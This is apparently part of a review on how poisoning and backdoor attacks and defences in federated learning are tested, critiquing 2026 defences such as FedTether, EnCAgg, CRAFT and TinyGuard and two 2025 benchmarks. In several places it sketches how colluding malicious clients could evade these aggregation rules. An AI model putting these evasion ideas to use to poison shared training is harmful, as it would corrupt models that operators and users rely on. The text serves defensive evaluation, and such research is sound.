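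### Two defences from 2026

Researchers still differ in how hard they try to break their own defences. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) presents a rule for small connected devices and describes it as robust across attacks. The server measures how far each update lies from the coordinate-wise median. Updates within a normal range, which the paper calls the dead zone, keep their full weight, and those beyond it quickly lose influence. If every update is in the dead zone, the rule is identical to plain averaging.

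The main test has ten clients, three of them malicious, and uses CIFAR10. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Aggregation rule | Stealthy attack | Sign flipping | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

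The last column is good evidence that FedTether copes with wildly wrong updates. The first column shows that FedTether avoids the losses of the median and Multi-Krum. It doesn't show that FedTether stops stealthy attacks, because plain averaging, which has no defence, did equally well. The stealthy attack is also milder than the original in *A Little Is Enough*, because the malicious clients don't coordinate.

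Al-Masri says that none of the attacks is adaptive. Al-Masri argues instead that an attacker who stays in the dead zone can do only limited harm, because each malicious update resembles that of an unusual honest client. This argument covers an attacker who works alone, and Al-Masri leaves colluding attackers to future work.

Deviations too small for FedTether to down-weight could matter a good deal. By the paper's formula, an update keeps its full weight up to a cutoff of at least 1.6 times a typical client's distance from the median. Honest clients deviate in different directions and partly cancel out, but three colluding clients can all deviate in the same direction. If all ten clients have equal weight and the median hardly moves, the three can shift the average by 0.3 × 1.6, or about half a typical client's distance, in every round. In the experiment by Baruch and colleagues, a shift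 of roughly that relative size more than halved a CIFAR10 model's peak accuracy. Their setting was different, so FedTether might do better, but the published tests don't show whether it would.

In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the server knows the identities of a few honest clients, at least two and at most half of all the honest ones. Each round, it projects every update onto the plane defined by the two directions in which the updates differ most. It then finds the cluster of points around the known honest clients and averages the full updates of the clients in that cluster.

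In the main tests, the attackers don't know this aggregation rule. Carlini and colleagues consider such an assumption unreasonable because designers should expect attackers to learn how a defence works. They let a defence keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out. The identity of the trusted clients might qualify, but the aggregation rule would not.

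EnCAgg's designers therefore added an attacker who knows the rule and sees the honest updates. This attacker starts from an honest update and changes it mainly perpendicular to the plane. The change hardly shows when the server forms clusters, but it still enters the average. The experiment must have used MNIST, because the accuracies are far above what the paper's CIFAR10 model reaches even without an attack.

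| Aggregation rule | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| Median | 95.1% | 71.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.9% | 76.1% |
| EnCAgg | 97.5% | 94.7% |

The result with 10 percent malicious clients is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by only about 4 points. With 60 percent, the attack was clearly dangerous, and EnCAgg withstood it because it has trusted clients to rely on despite the malicious majority. The adaptive attack also hurt EnCAgg more than the three standard attacks did, and checking for this difference is one of the tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

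Zhang and colleagues designed one attack against their own defence, and it failed on an easy dataset with 20 clients. This result doesn't show that the defence is robust in general, because a different attack might succeed. For example, two malicious clients could send huge updates in two harmless directions. The server would then probably choose those directions for its plane, and the remaining malicious clients might be able to push much harder in all the others. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this works.

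### What simple tests are good for

Simple attacks are a reasonable model of accidents. Al-Masri uses random noise to represent a faulty sensor or a corrupted transmission, and sign flipping to represent a malfunctioning device. An operator worried mainly about broken equipment has good reason to care about the last column of the FedTether table.

A defence that survives a more sophisticated attack still needs these tests. Plain averaging kept 68 percent accuracy under the stealthy attack but fell to 9 percent under random noise. A guarantee against arbitrary updates would cover both attacks, but surviving one sophisticated attack doesn't show that a defence will survive others.

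Simple tests can also expose mistakes in how an operator has set up a defence. The trimmed mean should cope with random noise from three of ten clients if the operator sets it to allow for three, so its collapse to 9.6 percent suggests that it was set to allow for fewer. An operator could easily repeat such a test after every software update.

Random tests are much worse than deliberate searches at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, while someone looking for it may find it quickly.

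Simple tests also matter because some attackers are careless or unskilled. Someone who floods an app with fake accounts and false data may never study its aggregation rule. If a simple attack succeeds, the defence also fails against every stronger attacker, since they could do the same.

An attacker who knows everything may not exist. It is reasonable to assume that attackers know the aggregation rule, especially if the operator uses public software, but much less reasonable to assume that they also see every honest client's update. Protecting against an all-knowing attacker can also reduce accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of accuracy in the absence of an attack may be too much.

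A defence should be tested against the strongest attacker that its threat model allows, which may be much weaker than the strongest imaginable. The same standard applies to researchers who attack other people's defences. If a defence is claimed to protect against up to 5 percent malicious clients, an attack with 20 percent may reveal a useful limit, but it doesn't refute the claim.

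## What cannot be compared when the threat model is missing or different?

Readers can use damage figures from two papers to rank the attacks only if both attacks faced the same defence under the same threat model, and to rank the defences only if both defences faced the same attacks. If a paper leaves out part of its threat model, readers can't check whether these conditions hold.

### Three papers with the same result

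In an invented example, three papers each report that making 20 percent of clients malicious lowered final accuracy by 30 points. All three use 100 clients and the same dataset, but each tests its own attack on its own defence.

| Paper | Clients per round | Updates the attacker sees | What the defence is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 | All | Nothing |
| B | 10, selected at random | Only those of malicious clients | Nothing |
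| C | All 100 | Only those of malicious clients | Exactly 20 clients are malicious |

The equal losses don't show that the attacks are equally good. The attack in paper A needed more knowledge to do the same damage, but it may have faced a much better defence. The losses also don't show which defence is better. Paper A's defence faced the best-informed attacker, but that attacker may have used a poor attack. Paper C's defence might do worse if its operator had to guess the number of malicious clients.

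It is unclear whether paper A or paper B describes the harder setting for a defence. In paper A, exactly 20 percent of the selected clients in every round are malicious. In paper B, about 10 percent of rounds have no malicious clients, while in about 2.5 percent at least half of the selected clients are malicious.

Some weaker conclusions still hold. Each paper shows that its defence can lose at least 30 points in its own setting. The defences in papers B and C could also lose at least that much to an attacker who saw the honest updates, but paper A doesn't support any conclusion about an attacker who sees less.

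Papers A and C could be ranked if both had used the median, a defence that doesn't take the number of malicious clients as an input. Paper C's attack would then be more efficient, because it would have done the same damage to the same defence with less knowledge. Paper B would still not be comparable, because its server selects only some of the clients.

### Assumptions that papers often leave out

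A percentage of malicious clients is unclear unless the paper states what it is a percentage of. For PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues reported malicious clients as a percentage of genuine clients, not of all clients. The share of poisoned data can also differ from the share of malicious clients. In most image tests in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 10 percent of clients are malicious, but each poisons only 20 of every 64 training examples. If all clients hold similar amounts of data, about 3 percent of the examples in an average round are poisoned. In the language tests, malicious clients poison all their examples, so the figure is 10 percent.

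Malicious clients' share of influence may also differ from their share of all clients. In some papers, the server weights all updates equally, while in others it gives more weight to clients that report more data. If one of ten clients claims to hold ten times as much data as each of the others, its weight rises from 10 to 53 percent.

When malicious clients participate can determine whether an attack works. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one fragment of a trigger, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. In the original experiments, this was more effective than training every malicious client on the whole trigger, but the malicious clients all took part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, the distributed attack did worse than the whole-trigger attack. Under plain averaging, it worked 38 percent of the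 time on CIFAR10, compared with 58 percent for the whole trigger, and 0.2 percent of the time on FEMNIST, compared with 65 percent. The distributed attack did better again when they restored conditions similar to the original ones. Sun and colleagues found little difference between scheduled and random participation, but their backdoor did not depend on combining fragments.

The start and length of the attack matter too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early soon disappeared. In the 15 papers that Lachnit and Karame compared, attacks last from one round to the whole of training. For attacks that optimise their trigger, a paper should also report how well the trigger works before the attack starts. Dao and colleagues found that the trigger of one such attack, IBA, worked up to 60 percent of the time on CIFAR10 before any client had poisoned the model. Poisoning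 may therefore account for as little as 40 percentage points of its final 100 percent success rate.

Papers rarely say whether malicious clients share data. This matters for Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make a backdoor last by changing only parameters that honest clients seldom change. Malicious clients with different data choose different parameters, so their updates reinforce one another less, and honest training overwrites some of their changes. Dao and colleagues found that the success of Neurotoxin and of Chameleon, another attack with the same aim, depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset.

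Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found on FEMNIST that an attacker can gain a good deal from seeing the honest updates, but readers cannot tell from an attack's name alone whether the attacker could see them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the FLPoison benchmark, describes *A Little Is Enough* as eavesdropping on honest updates, although the original version needs only the malicious clients' own data.

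Information given to the defence can also change a ranking. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, and it discarded exactly that many. They call it the best detector in their CIFAR10 tests, where more than 80 percent of the updates it discarded were malicious. In rounds without malicious clients, its false-alarm rate was necessarily zero, because the number it was given was zero and it discarded nothing. On FEMNIST, five other detectors had false-alarm rates between 5 and 99 percent in such rounds. A real server that selects clients at random would not have the exact number for each round.

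Clean data on the server can be a large advantage. FLTrust, which needs such data, came first against model poisoning in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Its average accuracy on handwritten digits was 92 percent, compared with 83 percent for DnC, the best defence that did not need clean data. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, because they consider this necessary for privacy. FLTrust is therefore not eligible for their benchmark.

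### Two benchmarks from 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, using two training methods and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round.

Even with these conditions fixed, the ranking of attacks depended on how much the honest clients' data differed. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over the defences, when each client sends a single gradient per round. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

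| Attack | Similar data | Varied data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% |

When clients held similar data, sign flipping was the strongest of these attacks and Min-Sum was among the weakest. When clients' data differed, Min-Sum was the strongest. A paper that tested only one setting would give the wrong impression of how the attacks rank in the other.

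The dataset also affected how the attacks ranked. Averaged over all settings, random noise was the strongest of eight model-poisoning attacks on CIFAR10 but the second weakest on digits. Such averages depend on which defences a benchmark includes. Several of the defences tested have little protection against very large updates, so a benchmark without those defences would make random noise look less dangerous.

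In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under model poisoning, Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35 percent, while that of FLTrust and DnC fell by about 1 percent. However, Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 malicious clients out of 50, so it did not apply when there were 24.

Dao and colleagues began their benchmark by listing what differed between earlier studies, including heterogeneity, learning rates, the amount of local training, the number of malicious clients, the share of poisoned data, the attack schedule, the weighting of updates and whether malicious clients shared data. They also found programming errors. For example, the published code for A3FL allowed altered images to contain impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker after they corrected this.

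They then tested the attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controls 10 percent of clients but knows neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, with clients selected at random. For comparison, they tested an attack in which malicious clients take part in only one round and enlarge their updates. The table shows how often a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked on CIFAR10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

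| Aggregation rule | 300-round attack | One-round attack with enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum was by far the best of these rules against the long attack, and the trimmed mean was the worst. Against the short attack, the trimmed mean stopped the backdoor almost completely and Krum failed. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum selects one of the enlarged updates because they lie close to one another. On handwritten characters, however, Krum stopped both attacks.

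A shared benchmark makes results comparable by fixing the threat model, but this can hide how much the results depend on it. The default of 10 percent malicious clients applies both to 100 clients with photographs and to 83,293 Reddit users, of whom the attacker then controls more than 8,000. With that many, model replacement succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50 percent success with eight malicious users. A test at 10 percent doesn't show whether an attack needs eight users or thousands.

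Whether a defence works can also depend on the share of malicious clients. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the MDAM defence stopped a backdoor when 10 percent of clients were malicious but failed at 20 percent. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that results with a fixed number of clients and a fixed malicious share may not carry over to real systems. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share, the lowest they tested was also 10 percent. The two benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about a system in which one phone in 10,000 is malicious.

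### Honest clients' training settings

Two papers can describe the attacker identically and still get different results because their honest clients train differently. Lachnit and Karame studied settings such as the learning rate, which determines how much a client changes its model at each training step. The papers they compared mostly used constant learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 for honest clients.

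A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that honest and malicious gradients have the same length but point in opposite directions, and that the malicious learning rate is β times the honest one. Under plain averaging, the malicious clients determine the direction of training only if

β × m/n > 1 − m/n.

With 10 percent malicious clients, β must exceed 9. If the attacker's learning rate stays the same, doubling the honest clients' learning rate halves β. Lachnit and Karame add that a higher learning rate can also help the model learn general patterns, which makes a backdoor harder to plant.

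In the published code for A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate drops sharply when the attack starts. Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else. After the attack, the backdoor's success was about 42 percent lower, and it worked on more than half of the marked images for up to 79 percent less time. The model's ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 percent.

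Their main experiment used CIFAR10 and 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, with ten clients selected per round. They trained the model honestly for 1,000 rounds, attacked it for 200 and then continued honest training for 4,000 more. For each honest learning rate, they tried several malicious ones so that the attacker could adapt. The table shows the effect of raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 under plain averaging.

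| Attack | Drop in highest success rate during the attack | Reduction in how long the backdoor lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4 points | 87% |
| Chameleon | 52 points | 100% |
| DarkFed | 41 points | 97% |
| FCBA | 32 points | 100% |

Higher learning rates for honest clients can reduce ordinary accuracy, so an operator can't raise them indefinitely. A rate of 0.2 gave about the same accuracy as 0.05 and much better resistance to backdoors. By tuning several settings together, Lachnit and Karame made A3FL's backdoor disappear 98.6 percent sooner without any defence, but ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

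Dao and colleagues found that a larger server step size made a backdoor take hold faster but also made it fade faster once the attack stopped. Researchers who measure success only during the attack could therefore recommend the opposite setting from those who measure only how long the backdoor lasts.

### Two papers from 2026

Two recent papers on defences show how much depends on the description of the experiment. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* proposes CRAFT, which compresses each update and gives less weight to clients whose updates respond unusually to compression. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises each update with a few statistics, such as its length and its share of near-zero values, and discards updates whose statistics are unusual.

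| | CRAFT | TinyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients in the main tests | 9 of 25 | 10 of 50 |
| Clients per round | All 25 | Not stated for the experiments |
| Differences between honest clients' data | Small, with a separate test of larger ones | Present, but degree not stated for the main tests |
| Number of malicious clients given to the defence | None | None |
| Number given to rival defences | Not stated | Not stated |
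| Clean data on the server | None | None |

The CRAFT paper states a threat model that limits malicious clients to a minority. A reader can conclude that CRAFT coped well with six attacks when 36 percent of clients were malicious and the honest clients held similar data. It had the highest final accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 points of the best defence in the others.

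The attackers in CRAFT's experiments know more than its threat model lists, so someone who read only the threat model would underestimate them. The threat model doesn't list knowledge of honest updates, but one attack reverses their average. In an adaptive version, the attacker tries different strengths on the complete defence and chooses the one that shifts the result furthest from the honest average.

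The comparison with rival defences is less informative. Bulyan's guarantee requires 4m + 3 ≤ n, which allows at most five malicious clients out of 25, so its failures against nine do not contradict the guarantee. The trimmed mean's results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of values dropped from each end. If it had dropped the nine highest and nine lowest of 25 values, it would have averaged the middle seven, and the result should usually be close to the median. But on customer purchases, under the attack that reverses the honest average, accuracy was 61 percent with the median and 0.7 percent with the trimmed mean, the same as with plain averaging. The trimmed mean may therefore have dropped fewer than nine values from each end.

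The result also doesn't apply to a server that selects only some clients each round. If the server selected ten of the 25 clients at random, at least half of those selected would be malicious in about 22 percent of rounds, which would violate CRAFT's central assumption.

TinyGuard states that malicious clients "cannot understand honest clients' local computations", but not whether they can see the resulting updates. An adaptive attack later in the paper imitates the statistics of an honest update. This doesn't settle the question, because the attacker might have computed that update from a malicious client's own data.

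The missing details affect the main result. In the main table, TinyGuard reaches 95.3 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 percent malicious clients and sign flipping. In a later table, it reaches only 67.8 percent with the same dataset, attack, malicious share and number of clients. Only the later table specifies the degree of heterogeneity, so a difference in heterogeneity may explain the gap. TinyGuard's accuracy in the main table is close to the trimmed mean's 94.9 percent there, while its later accuracy is close to the 68.6 percent Krum reached in the main table. The paper doesn't report results for the rival defenses in the later setting.

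The main accuracy tables in Mahdavi and colleagues' paper leave out plain averaging, so they don't show how much harm the attacks would do without a defence. Sign flipping by 20 percent of clients, for instance, may only slow training. The paper also reports a "detection precision" of about 0.80 without defining it. If this is the share of clients that the defence classified correctly, a defence that flagged nobody would also score 0.80, because 80 percent of the clients were honest.

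In the adaptive test, the attacker could closely imitate the statistics of honest updates only by reducing the similarity between the malicious update and the harmful direction to 0.07, where 1 means identical directions. Mahdavi and colleagues call this comparable to random noise and conclude that an attacker cannot be both stealthy and effective. But two random directions in a model with 60,000 parameters typically have a similarity of about 0.004. An attacker who maintained a similarity of 0.07 in every round might do considerable harm, and the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy under this attack.

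The paper supports the narrower conclusion that TinyGuard did about as well as the trimmed mean against four simple attacks in the main tests on digits.

### What to report

A paper would avoid most of these problems by stating the following:

- the numbers N, n, M and m, how the server selects clients, and how it weights their updates;
- whether malicious clients are compromised or fake, what data they hold, and whether they share it;
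- the rounds in which the attack starts and ends;
- what the attacker knows about the shared model, the honest updates and the aggregation rule, including its settings;
- what each defence is told, including the rivals, and whether the server holds clean data;
- the honest clients' training settings and how much their data differ;
- accuracy without an attack and under plain averaging, whether each figure is final or peak accuracy, and, for a backdoor, how often the trigger works on an unpoisoned model.

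Even a complete description covers only one threat model. Suppose one defence loses 2 points of accuracy when 1 percent of clients are malicious and 40 points when 20 percent are, while another loses 8 points and 15 points at the same shares. A test at 20 percent favours the second defence, but the operator of a large phone network should probably choose the first. A curve of accuracy loss at several shares of malicious clients would let both operators and researchers make the comparison they need.

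Researchers could plot damage against the share of malicious clients, with a separate curve for each level of knowledge: an attacker who has only the malicious clients' data, one who also sees the honest updates, and one who knows the aggregation rule as well. These curves would also help reveal weak attacks, because the best possible attack can't do less damage with more knowledge or more malicious clients. If a curve falls as the malicious share rises, or if a better-informed attacker does less damage at the same share, either the researchers haven't found the best attack or the difference is due to chance.

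Testing five shares of malicious clients at three levels of attacker knowledge would require 15 settings for each pair of attack and defence on a given dataset. Zhang and colleagues already ran eight per pair across their two datasets. Faster software makes the extra work more practical. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR10, Dao and colleagues' program took less than a seventh as long as FLPoison. Very small shares require large populations, but their version of FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, enough to test a share as low as 0.03 percent.
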